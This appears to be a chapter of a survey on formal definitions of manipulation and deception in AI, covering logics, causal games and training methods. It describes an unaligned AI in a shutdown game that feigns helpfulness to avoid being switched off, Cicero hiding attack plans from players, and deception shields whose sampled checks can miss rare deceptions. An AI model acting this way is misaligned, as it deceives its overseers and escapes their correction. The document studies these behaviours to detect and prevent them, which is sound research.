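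They say they don't explicitly model deception by telling the truth, and treat it as a case of persuasion. Their formula still covers the half-truth if p is "the car is sound", because it refers to the belief the seller produces, not the sentence he uses. It doesn't cover a seller who expects most buyers to draw the wrong conclusion but can't be sure this one will, because it requires him to know that his words will work.

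Using knowledge this way also changes the verdict on the insurance fraud. The driver did not knowingly cause the death if he had no idea that anyone would die. But if he knew and crashed anyway, he caused the death intentionally under Bonnet and colleagues' condition, while Leturc and Bonnet can still classify it as an effect that was not deliberate. A drafter who wants to hold sellers responsible for the false beliefs they foresee should prefer the knowledge condition.

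### Gradual influence

Manipulation often happens gradually. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) gives each argument in a conversation a strength between 0 and 1 for each participant. Supporting arguments raise the strength and attacking arguments lower it. A participant starts to believe a claim when its strength passes a threshold. The speaker has manipulated the listener if the listener's belief changes in this way and the speaker both intended the change and concealed something about how it came about.

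Brännström and colleagues use a real conversation between a chatbot and a man later sentenced to nine years for trying to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The man said he thought that killing her was his purpose, and the chatbot called this very wise. When he asked why, it answered that he was very well trained. Brännström and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3. In their model, the strength of the man's belief in his purpose rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after the praise, falls to 0.4 when he asks why, and returns to 0.8 after the answer. They had to assign both participants' beliefs themselves, since a transcript records only words. For instance, they treat "That's very wise" as a lie, which requires assuming that the chatbot disbelieves it.

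Earlier logics mainly modeled single honest or dishonest acts by the speaker, and following the listener's belief from one turn to the next improves on them. The other two conditions, intention and concealment, are weaker. Brännström and colleagues express intention as the speaker's belief about what the listener will believe next, so anyone who expects an effect counts as intending it. That would at least cover the indifferent seller. They define concealment as the listener accepting every step in a chain of arguments but seeing no direct link between the speaker's argument and the claim it serves.

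An honest answer to an objection has this structure. Suppose a mechanic tells a buyer that a car's engine is failing, and she objects that it runs quietly. He truthfully replies that the seller has just filled it with thick oil, and she changes her mind. His reply supports his claim only by defeating her objection, so she sees no direct link between the oil and the failing engine. He expected to convince her and did, which makes him a manipulator by this definition.

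### Systems that nobody designed to manipulate

The logics assume that the modeller already knows what each agent believes and intends. A company that trains a sales chatbot doesn't know this about the chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a digital platform and keeps whichever ones lead more people to buy. The algorithm could end up using a tactic that would be manipulation if a person had chosen it, although nobody planned to manipulate anyone.

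Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, therefore define manipulation by what it does, without mentioning intention. A language agent, meaning a trained system that acts only by producing text, communicates manipulatively if a person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of these reasons:

- The communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
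- The person adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person was under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing what it said.

Their definition of deception has a similar form. The person registers a signal, or the lack of one, and responds in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if the signal meant that something was true, when it is actually false.

"Benefit" can mean a higher reward or a lower loss during training. Kenton and colleagues include it in their definition to separate manipulation from mistakes. Suppose a chatbot earns a reward for every sale. If it mentions the inspection and the buyer wrongly concludes that the car is sound and buys it, the chatbot has manipulated her. If its reward depended on how satisfied she was a month later, the same sentence would lower its reward, and the definition would count it as an error. This distinction makes sense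 for an engineer, who can remove a systematic benefit by changing the reward but can't eliminate every random mistake. It doesn't reflect the harm to the buyer, who gets the same bad engine in both cases.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is very broad, since any one of its three causes is enough. It includes graphic warnings about smoking, jokes that depend on a brief false belief, and stories that play on the emotions. They would rather know about all such cases and then decide which ones matter. That is reasonable for a monitoring tool, but a prohibition with the same scope would stop a chatbot from telling such jokes.

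### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It reviews ways to measure each element and finds problems with all of them.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. An engineer can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of how the system's decisions affect other variables and eventually its reward. If a path from a sales program's decisions to its reward runs through buyers' beliefs, the program has an incentive to control those beliefs. But an honest program has the same path, because telling buyers that a sound car is sound also leads to sales. The engineer also has to choose the variables, and the system may not distinguish "beliefs" from "preferences"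 as she does. A system can also manipulate people without such an incentive. A language model trained to imitate internet text can reproduce the manipulation in that text, which is why Carroll and colleagues object to Kenton and colleagues' reliance on the objective function alone.

Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by accident. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Most proposed tests need access to the system's world model and objective, which can't simply be read off a language model. Another approach is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. But if the definition leaves intent out, a program that tries a guilt trip once, at random, while exploring during training would count as a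 manipulator.

To measure covertness, a researcher could ask buyers whether they knew that the chatbot was trying to influence them. But they may not know, and the question may prompt them to say yes. She could instead test how well they understand the system, such as by asking them to predict what it will do. But few people understand how a language model works, and even its designers don't fully understand it. By that measure, nearly everything it tells people is covert, including the correct price of the car. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they find no general answer to what the person must be unaware of. It could be the system's method, its training, or the fact that a system is involved.

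Richens and colleagues define an action as harming someone if she would have been better off overall had nobody performed it, and Carroll and colleagues adopt this definition as a starting point. Applying it requires specifying what would have happened without the action.

### Change compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the person's earlier state, which makes any significant change in her suspect. This is a poor choice because people change anyway, often for the better. People read a news service because it changes what they believe, and a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises would be useless if it left its students' beliefs unchanged.

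In earlier work, Carroll and other colleagues instead used "natural shifts", the changes a person would have undergone without the system. Farquhar and colleagues similarly let a designer specify a natural course for a "delicate state". This state consists of the parts of a person, such as her beliefs or moods, that the system should have no incentive to change.

Suppose a buyer is 70 per cent sure that a failing engine is good. An honest sales program would lower that to 5 per cent, and a misleading one would raise it to 92 per cent. With no program, she would have asked a garage and ended up 10 per cent sure.

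| Program | Her confidence afterwards | Distance from where she started | Distance from her natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 65 points | 5 points |
| Misleading | 92% | 22 points | 82 points |

The honest program looks about three times as bad as the misleading one when measured from her starting belief. Measuring from her natural shift reverses the order, but only because the garage would have told her the truth. If she would instead have asked a cousin who wrongly told her the engine was fine, and ended up 95 per cent sure, the misleading program would be only 3 points from her natural shift and the honest one 90 points away.

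For a question of fact such as the state of an engine, a drafter can avoid this problem by comparing the buyer's belief with the truth. Natural shifts are more useful for preferences, which have no truth to compare with, but the baseline still depends on choices that people will dispute. Without a recommender system, a user might see posts in random order, by date, or on a competitor's site, or might not go online at all. Her views might also have become more polarised without it, in which case a system that kept to her natural shift would polarise them too.

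Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what they want. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. But a company whose income depends on the answer has a reason to ignore it, and a user who approves afterwards may do so because the system has changed what she approves of.

### Manipulation with true statements

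True statements can manipulate through the conclusions people draw from them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells another person about real recent plane crashes to keep her from flying. If she concludes that flying is far more dangerous than it is, she has a false belief, and a rule that covers unstated conclusions applies. But she might still estimate the risk accurately and stay home because the stories frightened her. A rule against false beliefs would not apply then, as with the buyer who missed her bus.

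In such cases the listener may still lack a belief about what the speaker is doing. Klenk points out that hidden influence implies exactly this: the victim has no belief, or a false one, about the manipulator's intentions. He counts this as deception in a broad sense. A drafter could therefore try forbidding Leturc and Bonnet's manipulation outright:

¬D_s(E_b buy ∧ ¬K_b D_s E_b buy)

In a showroom this doesn't help much. Everyone knows that a car seller is trying to sell cars, so he can say that his aim was never hidden. The buyer didn't know how he was pursuing it. The rule has to mention his means, so let m be any fact on the drafter's list that helps to bring about the purchase, such as "the last bus has gone":

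¬(D_s m ∧ ¬K_b D_s m)

In words, the seller must not deliberately bring about m unless the buyer knows that he is doing so.

| Case | Does the seller break the rule? |
|---|---|
| He keeps her talking so that she will miss her last bus | Yes, because she doesn't know that he did it on purpose |
| He plays cheerful music to put her in a good mood, and she doesn't notice | Yes |
| He openly tells her how guilty she should feel if she leaves without buying | No, because she knows what he is doing |
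| He mentions the inspection, and she realises that he wants her to think the car is sound | No, because she is mistaken only about the car and about what he believes |

The last case is the original half-truth, so this rule can supplement a rule against false beliefs but can't replace it.

The music example suggests that the rule is too broad. An honest seller who puts his best photograph first would also break it if buyers didn't realise why he had put it there. Alan Strudler's condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests narrowing the rule to influence that has its effect "only because the person is unaware" of it. The buyer would probably still buy the car if she learned about the music, but she would have left in time for her bus if she had known why the seller was still talking. The drafter has to apply this test at the moment of the influence, because by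 the time the bus has gone, it is too late for that knowledge to change what she does.

To apply the narrower rule, someone must predict what the buyer would have done if she had known, which requires a model of her choices as well as her beliefs. The rule also requires the seller to disclose his methods, but a disclosure can itself influence the buyer. Leturc and Bonnet's online seller, for example, told his customer that she was free to check the information herself. Leturc and Bonnet chose this phrase because social psychologists have found that telling people they are free to choose can make them more likely to do what the speaker wants.

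Rules about missing beliefs don't cover an open guilt trip. The daughter who cancelled her trip to New York knew what her father wanted, how he was trying to get it and why it was working. A drafter who thinks he wronged her needs a separate rule about the pressure one person may put on another, like the third cause in Kenton and colleagues' definition.

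## Deception in structural causal games

Several of the rules so far depend on what a listener would have done if she had known something. When a situation is simple enough to write down as a game, a researcher can calculate this by drawing a graph of what influences what, changing one part of it, and working out how each agent would respond. Francis Rhys Ward and others have used such graphs to define deception entirely in terms of behaviour, so nobody has to look inside an agent to find out what it believes or intends.

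### Causal graphs for games

The graphs contain three kinds of variable. A chance variable is a fact that no agent chooses, a decision variable is an agent's choice, and a utility variable is an agent's payoff. The car sale could look like this:

| Variable | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Engine: good or failing | Chance | Nothing |
| Remark: mentions the inspection or says nothing | Seller's decision | Engine |
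| Purchase: buys or leaves | Buyer's decision | Remark |
| Seller's payoff | Utility | Purchase |
| Buyer's payoff | Utility | Engine, purchase |

An arrow from a variable to a decision is an information link, which means the agent sees the variable before choosing. The buyer can't see the state of the engine, so no arrow runs from it to her purchase.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, such as "mention the inspection whatever the engine is like". Once every agent has a policy, the graph determines the probability of each outcome, and so each agent's expected utility, which is its average payoff weighted by those probabilities. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

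*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces these models to Koller and Milch, who added several agents' decisions and payoffs to an ordinary probability graph. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) turned such graphs into structural causal games, in which the arrows stand for causes and all the randomness comes from a "setting" drawn at the start. The setting and the agents' policies determine everything else. To find out what would have happened if the buyer had seen the engine, a researcher keeps the setting, adds the missing arrow and recalculates.

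She also has to decide whether the agents know about the change in time to adapt to it. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a firm that can see whether an applicant has a degree but not whether he is hard-working. If a law required everyone to go to university, a firm that knew about the law would stop treating a degree as evidence of hard work, while a firm that didn't know would go on hiring as before.

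### An incentive to deceive, defined without beliefs

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. They took their inspiration from Kenton and colleagues' definition, which also avoids both. Their version has three steps, each of which applies to a speaker at a Nash equilibrium:

- The speaker has an incentive to influence the listener's decision if there is some worse policy it could have followed that would have led to a different decision, however the listener best responded to it.
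- The speaker has an incentive to signal a fact if it has an incentive to influence the listener, but would have none if the listener could see the fact directly.
- The speaker has an incentive to deceive the listener about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it, and the listener acts differently from how she would act if she saw it.

Their main example is a game between an AI system and a human who can shut it down. The AI is equally likely to be aligned with the human's preferences or unaligned, and only the AI can see which. It gets 1 for acting according to its type (helping if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and −1 for acting against it. It also gets 10 if the human leaves it on and −10 if she shuts it down. The human gets 1 for leaving an aligned AI on or shutting an unaligned one down, and −1 otherwise.

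Suppose the human shuts the AI down only if it doesn't help. The AI could either act according to its type, which Ward and colleagues call the naive policy, or always help.

| AI's policy | Type | What happens | AI gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Aligned | Helps, stays on | 11 | 1 |
| Naive | Unaligned | Doesn't help, human shuts it down | −9 | 1 |
| Always help | Aligned | Helps, stays on | 11 | 1 |
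| Always help | Unaligned | Helps, stays on | 9 | −1 |

The naive policy earns the AI 1 on average, and always helping earns it 10, so it always helps. The human can't do better by changing her policy. Both types help, so the odds that the AI is aligned are still even, and she expects 0 whether she leaves it on or shuts it down. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

At this equilibrium the human never shuts the AI down. If the AI had followed the naive policy, she would have shut it down half the time, so the AI has an incentive to influence her. If she could see the AI's type, she would shut down exactly the unaligned ones, whatever the AI did. This means the AI's influence depends on her not seeing its type, so it has an incentive to signal. Because she leaves unaligned AIs on but would shut them down if she saw their type, the AI also has an incentive to deceive her.

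The human in this game knows that an unaligned AI would help too, and she rightly thinks that this one is as likely to be unaligned as not. She doesn't know which it is, but on Mahon's view leaving someone ignorant is different from deceiving them. Ward and colleagues give two further examples where their definition of deception covers leaving someone ignorant.

In the first example, an AI predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault. It receives a reward of 1 for a precise prediction, in coordinates that the human operator cannot understand, and 0 for a plain answer. It always gives the coordinates, so the human can only guess. She would always answer correctly if she saw the diamond, so the AI has an incentive to deceive her, although it gains nothing from her confusion.

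In the second, an AI in a nuclear command system can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. Its goal is to prevent any launch, while the human wants to launch only if the report warns of an attack. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it does. The human won't launch without the report but would launch 30 per cent of the time with it, so the AI withholds it. That counts as an incentive to deceive her about something the AI doesn't know. If the chance were 70 per cent, the human would always launch without the report, so the AI would deliver it and would have no incentive to deceive her.

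Ward and colleagues call a policy truthful if the listener acts as though she had seen the fact, however the other agents best respond to the policy. They prove that in a two-agent game, a speaker with an incentive to signal a fact has an incentive to deceive about it exactly when its policy is not truthful. They also prove that if the speaker affects the listener's payoff only through her own decision, she does best when the speaker is truthful. In the shutdown game, the listener's payoff is 1 if the AI is truthful and 0 at the equilibrium. Because this definition of deception is broad, an engineer who shows that a system has no incentive to deceive has ruled out a wide range of behavior, including withheld reports and incomprehensible answers.

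The definition is too broad for a prohibition, and Ward and colleagues describe its generality as both a strength and a weakness. They suggest adding intention and replacing truthfulness with honesty, which would require the speaker to signal only what it has observed. The AI that withholds an unread report would then not count as deceptive. But they warn that a system could meet a standard of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs, like a seller who avoids looking under the bonnet.

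### Reading belief from behaviour

A later definition puts belief and intention back, but still refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent believes a proposition if two conditions hold:

1. It acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true.
2. It would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

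After hearing about the inspection, the buyer buys the car. She would also have bought it if she had seen that the engine was good, and she would have left if she had seen that it was failing. So she believes that the engine is good, and her belief is false because the engine is failing.

On this definition, a person's stakes determine how sure she has to be before she counts as believing something, so the rule's drafter doesn't have to set a threshold. The remark about the inspection raised the buyer's confidence in the engine from 70 to 92 per cent. Suppose a good car at this price is worth £2,000 to her, and a failing one would cost her £8,000. She should then buy if she is more than 80 per cent sure, so the remark changes her decision from leaving to buying and gives her the belief that the engine is good. If a failing engine would cost her £30,000, she should still leave at 92 per cent,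 and she doesn't count as believing that the engine is good.

The drawback of this definition is that it only counts beliefs that affect what someone does. A dealer who wants the car for its seats will buy it whatever the engine is like. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) explain in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that nobody can identify an agent's belief from its behaviour in such a case. Under the definition, the seller could tell the dealer anything about the engine without deceiving him. Fehige and Wessels would reject that result because they think a false belief is a harm in itself, but it matters less to a drafter who wants to protect people's decisions.

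With belief defined in this way, a speaker S deceives a listener T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

S intentionally causes an outcome, roughly, if S would have been willing to choose a different policy had that outcome been certain anyway.

### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller can see which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack.

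The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 for defending if it is strong, or for retreating if it is weak.

Suppose the target attacks only those who retreat. An honest signaller defends if it is strong and retreats if it is weak. A strong one gets 3, and a weak one gets 1, because the target attacks it. The average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the signaller always defends, a strong one still gets 3, and a weak one gets 2, because it avoids the attack but has to defend, which it dislikes. The average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.

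Always defending is therefore slightly better for the signaller. The target does worse. It decides correctly every time against an honest signaller but only nine times in ten against one that always defends, so its average utility falls from 1 to 0.9. Attacking defenders would give it an average of only 0.1, because nine in ten are strong. It still has no reason to change its policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

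Now suppose that the signaller is weak and defends. The proposition is "the signaller is strong".

*Intention.* If the target were certain not to attack, whatever the signaller did, an honest signaller would get 3 whether it was strong or weak, while one that always defended would still average 2.9. The signaller would then switch to honesty. This means it always defended to prevent an attack, so it intentionally causes the target's decision.

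The target doesn't attack. It also wouldn't have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have if it had seen that the signaller was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

*The signaller's own belief.* The signaller defends whether it sees that it is strong or that it is weak. Its behaviour doesn't respond to its type, so it fails the second condition for believing that it is strong, and the third clause holds. (Sahbane and colleagues say at this point that the signaller does not believe it is weak. That is also true on their definition, but the clause concerns "strong".)

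All three clauses hold when a weak signaller defends, so it deceives the target. A strong signaller that defends does not deceive the target, because the target's belief is true.

Oddly, the signaller counts as believing neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it sees its type before it acts. It says the same thing whatever its type, so it looks exactly like a signaller that doesn't know its type. This isn't a problem here, since the third clause requires only that the signaller not believe the falsehood. It would matter if a drafter wanted to treat liars more severely than bluffers, as Sakama and colleagues do.

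The behavioural definition also matters for speakers who are sincerely wrong. Suppose a seller thinks the engine is good when it is failing, and would have mentioned the inspection even if he had known the truth. Most philosophers would say that he made a mistake. On the behavioural definition, he does not believe the engine is good, because seeing that it was failing would not have changed what he said. If he wanted the sale and the buyer believed him, he deceived her. Starace and colleagues distinguish persuasion from deception in the same way, since they say a persuader operates as though what he promotes is true. That seems a reasonable standard for a sales program, because a company wants to know what the program would say about a failing engine. It is harsher for a person, because he is blamed for what he would have said if he had known the truth, even though he didn't know it.

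### Did the signal cause the false belief?

The target in the war game starts 90 per cent sure that the signaller is strong. If it couldn't see what the signaller did, it wouldn't attack, and it would already satisfy both conditions for believing "strong". Seeing the signaller defend doesn't change its confidence, since it knows that weak signallers defend too.

So the weak signaller preserved a false belief that the target already had rather than creating one, which most accounts also count as deception. If it had followed the honest policy, it would have retreated, and the target would have realised that it was weak and attacked. The signaller therefore made a difference compared with an honest signaller, but not compared with no signal at all.

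Sahbane and colleagues' definition doesn't specify what to compare the listener's belief with, because no clause links the speaker to that belief. The first clause links the speaker to the listener's decision, and the second requires only that the listener have a false belief. Suppose the buyer's brother has already convinced her that the engine is good. She still thinks the car is too expensive, so the seller, who knows that the engine is failing, takes £300 off the price, and she buys it. He intentionally caused her decision. She falsely believes that the engine is good, since she would have left if she had seen it, and he doesn't share that belief. All three clauses hold, so by this definition he deceived her about the engine by giving her a discount. He may well be at fault for keeping quiet, but the discount didn't deceive her about anything.

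The 2022 definition avoids this result because it requires the speaker's influence to disappear once the listener can see the fact. A discount would still sway a buyer who could see that the engine was good, so under this definition the seller has no incentive to signal and therefore none to deceive. But if he also mentions the inspection when he offers the discount, his influence still doesn't disappear when she can see the engine, so the definition doesn't count the half-truth as deception either. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs explicitly. A drafter could repair the later definition by adding a fourth clause, that the listener would not have held the false belief if the speaker had followed some specified honest policy. The definition would then exclude the discount but still cover the weak signaller.

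Neither definition covers Sartre's prisoner, who tried to mislead his guards and accidentally told them the truth. The definition in the survey *AI Deception* (2025) does. It also leaves out intention, but it compares the listener's belief with the speaker's belief instead of with the facts, so a deceived listener can still be right. This suits an investigator looking for untrustworthy systems, since a system shouldn't be cleared just because what it said happened to be true. But it poorly describes what happened to the guards, who learned the location of the man they were looking for.

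### Removing the path

An engineer who can detect deception in a game can also try to train an agent to avoid it. One method changes the agent's incentives. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed it for the delicate parts of a person mentioned earlier, such as her political beliefs. Designers would struggle to write a reward for having the right political beliefs, and many would think it wrong to try.

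Their solution is to reward the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The trainer calculates what reward the agent's actions would have received if the delicate part had been as it would be under some default action. If a customer would have left without buying under the default, a sales program trained this way would get the same reward whether or not its remarks led her to buy. Because its actions can't affect its reward through her beliefs, it has no incentive to control those beliefs.

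In the war game, Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training. The signaller can then affect only the reward of 1 it gets for doing what its type prefers, so it learns the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

This works because each type happens to prefer honesty. Suppose that weak signallers also liked defending. A signaller trained without the arrow would then always defend, and the target would still spare the weak ones by mistake. This would not count as deception under the definition, because the signaller would have defended even if no attack had been possible. It resembles the seller who mentions the inspection to everyone and doesn't care what they conclude. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although their method removes the incentive to influence the delicate part, the agent may still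 affect it as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, they suggest, because people hear from many sides and can think for themselves, but a buyer who has heard only from the seller has less protection.

The trainer also needs a good causal model to calculate, in simulation, how much of an agent's influence on its reward passed through the delicate part. Experiments generally can't measure this, except for effects within a single time step.

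### Shielding

Sahbane and colleagues' own method is a shield, which checks each new policy for deception before the agent adopts it. The shield's checking program receives the game, the agents' policies, a reference policy for the speaker, and a proposition. For every possible setting it works out:

- whether the speaker intends to cause the listener's decision, compared with the reference policy;
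- whether the listener believes the proposition;
- whether the speaker believes it;
- whether it is true.

The program reports deception if there is any setting in which the speaker intends to cause the decision, the listener believes the proposition, the speaker doesn't believe it, and the proposition is false. Because the program tries every setting, it detects all cases that fit the definition and no others.

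Training starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever the agent finds one that earns more, the program compares it with the current reference. The new policy replaces the reference if it passes and is discarded if it fails. In the war game, the honest policy earns 2.8. The agent soon finds that always defending earns 2.9, but the program reports deception when the signaller is weak, so the agent keeps the honest policy.

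The second game shows an advantage of the shield over removing the path. The speaker sees a number, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends the listener a number. The listener then bets on what the speaker saw. The speaker usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the listener bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Only the speaker knows when this is the case.

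An honest speaker always reports the true number, while a deceptive one reports the next number up when that gives it more utility. The deceptive speaker's reports are still right nine times in ten overall, so the listener does best to follow them. If the speaker gets a utility of 1 from a right bet and 2 from a profitable wrong one, its average utility is 1 from honesty and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 from deception.

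If the trainer removes the arrow between the report and the bet, the speaker's report no longer affects its reward, so it has no reason to send one number over another. The listener can then only guess, and is right a third of the time. The shield leaves the arrow in place and blocks only the deceptive policy.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| None | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
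| Removing the path | Honest, best honest reward | Not deceptive, learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Honest, best honest reward | Honest, best honest reward |

The betting game is closer than the war game to most uses of AI. People consult an adviser or a teacher because they want their decisions influenced, and an agent with no incentive to influence them has no reason to do it well. This is a strong argument for a method that distinguishes honest from deceptive influence.

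The experiments are weak evidence that shielding would work elsewhere. The program that blocks deceptive policies uses the same definition of deception that the researchers used to judge the trained agent, and it checks every case, so a shielded agent could hardly have turned out deceptive. Shielding also requires a safe reference policy, the listener's policy, and the proposition that the speaker might deceive her about. A company could know all three for a game with two types and two actions, but for a sales chatbot it would have to guess which of countless propositions a customer might get wrong.

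Sahbane and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and list most of its limits themselves. Both games are easy to solve by hand. Each lasts one time step, so nobody can build up trust and then exploit it. The listener's policy is fixed, whereas a real customer who had lost money would stop believing the seller. Nobody knows whether the shield would lead an agent to a good policy in a harder game.

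Checking every setting also quickly becomes impossible, since a conversation that depends on 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion settings. The researchers suggest checking a random sample, but the check would then lose its guarantee. A program that tested 1,000 random settings would have about a 90% chance of missing a deception that occurs in one setting in 10,000. An agent that deceived only when the reward was unusually large, like the speaker in the betting game, would be the hardest to catch.

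A fixed listener has the advantage that it can represent someone who misunderstands the game. In an equilibrium, as Hammond and colleagues define it, every agent knows the game's structure and probabilities. The buyer in the original car sale does not, because she wrongly thinks that inspections cover the whole car. The researcher can model her by writing her policy by hand, as "buy if he mentions the inspection", and the definition will count her as deceived. As with the belief label in temporal logic, the result then depends on whose policy the researcher writes in.

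### From games to language models

In 2026 researchers began to use the definition as a test for systems too complicated to draw as a game. Starace and colleagues propose four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A project falls under the scheme only if its system meets the definition's three clauses. The researchers then score it on five dimensions, including how severe and how reversible the possible harm is, and the highest score determines its level. Starace and colleagues chose the definition because it requires no access to a system's inner states and because it covers deception by true statements.

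One of their eight cases is Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. When Cicero planned to attack a player, a filter rejected any message that would have revealed the plan, so the player saw only friendly ones. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who had not been told that one player was a program. Starace and colleagues conclude that Cicero deceived them about its intentions and about whether it was human, and place it at the second level.

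They reach this verdict by describing the system in words, without specifying a reference policy or calculating what anyone would have done otherwise. They make a convincing case that Cicero deceived players about its intentions, since a player who knew of a coming attack would surely have prepared for it. The case that it deceived them about being human is less convincing. By the definition, players believed Cicero was human only if they would have played differently against a program. Starace and colleagues cite as evidence that no message showed anyone had noticed, which doesn't establish that players would have played differently.

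A companion experiment supports their decision not to require a lie. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, built a system that infers what another agent in a text-based role-playing game wants and then steers it towards something else. True statements with misleading framing accounted for 88.5 per cent of its successful deceptions (Starace and colleagues later gave the figure as 95.8 per cent). A fact-checker would have missed these deceptions, as it would have missed the car seller's. The targets were language models playing 36 kinds of character, so the figure may differ for people.

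Other researchers doubt that behaviour is enough to identify deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, though nothing in it makes concealment more likely than admission. Anyone who sees only the transcripts of those cases will call the system deceptive.

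The three clauses handle this example correctly because they concern what an agent would have done as well as what it did. The second coin would land the same way whatever the user was going to do next, so the system does not intentionally cause the user's decision. But the example shows that a single transcript is not enough to check the clauses. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods: denying a real trade, which protects the profits, and admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. A model that favours only the first is responding to what the lie would achieve. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, some behaviour that looked deceptive had no such mechanism behind it, but in other cases the recipient's knowledge affected the model's preference for deceiving.

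Shkolnikov also separates whether a model deceives from where it got the strategy, which might have come from its training data or from a role in the prompt. A rule that protects listeners can ignore where the strategy came from, because the deceived listener is no better off either way.

The clauses about belief are also hard to apply in practice. In the war game, a researcher can make the signaller weak and be certain that it sees this, but with a language model she can only change the text it reads. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model then behaves differently, it is hard to tell whether its beliefs have changed, it is playing a role, or it is being deliberately misleading. A sales chatbot that reads "the engine is failing" and keeps praising the car may be deceiving the customer, or may have taken the sentence as part of an exercise.

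## Testing what a speaker believes and intends

Starace and colleagues had to judge what Cicero intended and believed before they could conclude that it deceived its opponents. Most definitions of deception require some such judgment about the speaker. A court trying a human seller can read his messages, question him, and assume that he wants what sellers usually want. An auditor of a sales chatbot can assume much less, but she can rerun the same conversation with one thing changed, which no court can do with a person. One definition of intention is based on how an agent responds to such changes.

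### Intention and the alternatives

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) sets out the notion of intention that the war game relied on. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided it was also certain to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he still would if only the loss of the car were certain. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

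The car seller mentions the inspection so that the buyer will think the engine is good and buy the car. If she were certain to think so anyway, he would have no reason to mention it, so he intends her to have the false belief as well as to buy the car. A colleague who mentions the inspection only because head office tells him to would do so whatever she already believed. He doesn't intend her to form the false belief, even if he knows she will.

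Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what someone is trying to achieve, from indirect intent, which also covers side effects he is almost certain will follow. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. The definition in Ward et al. covers only direct intent, so a drafter who wants to hold the colleague responsible has to add a clause covering the side effects he foresaw.

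The formal version compares the policy that the agent follows, π, with another that it could have followed, π̂. EU stands for expected utility:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with the outcome fixed)

"Fixed" means that in certain settings, the outcome is whatever it would have been under π. If fixing it makes π̂ at least as good as π, then the outcome was the agent's reason for choosing π over π̂. The sets of outcomes and settings must be minimal, so an auditor can't include any that aren't needed to make π̂ at least as good as π.

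Ward and colleagues' main example is a video recommender. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender can see which she prefers. It can show her comedy, drama or something addictive. She watches if the video is addictive or matches her taste, and the recommender gets 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't.

Suppose a recommender always shows a user addictive videos, which earns it a reward of 1. Showing her the opposite of what she likes would earn 0, but it would also earn 1 if she were certain to watch anyway, so the recommender intends her to watch. Showing her what she likes already earns 1, so no outcome explains why the recommender chose addictive videos over that policy. An auditor who asks why a system manipulated someone when it could have helped her may find that the system was indifferent between the two.

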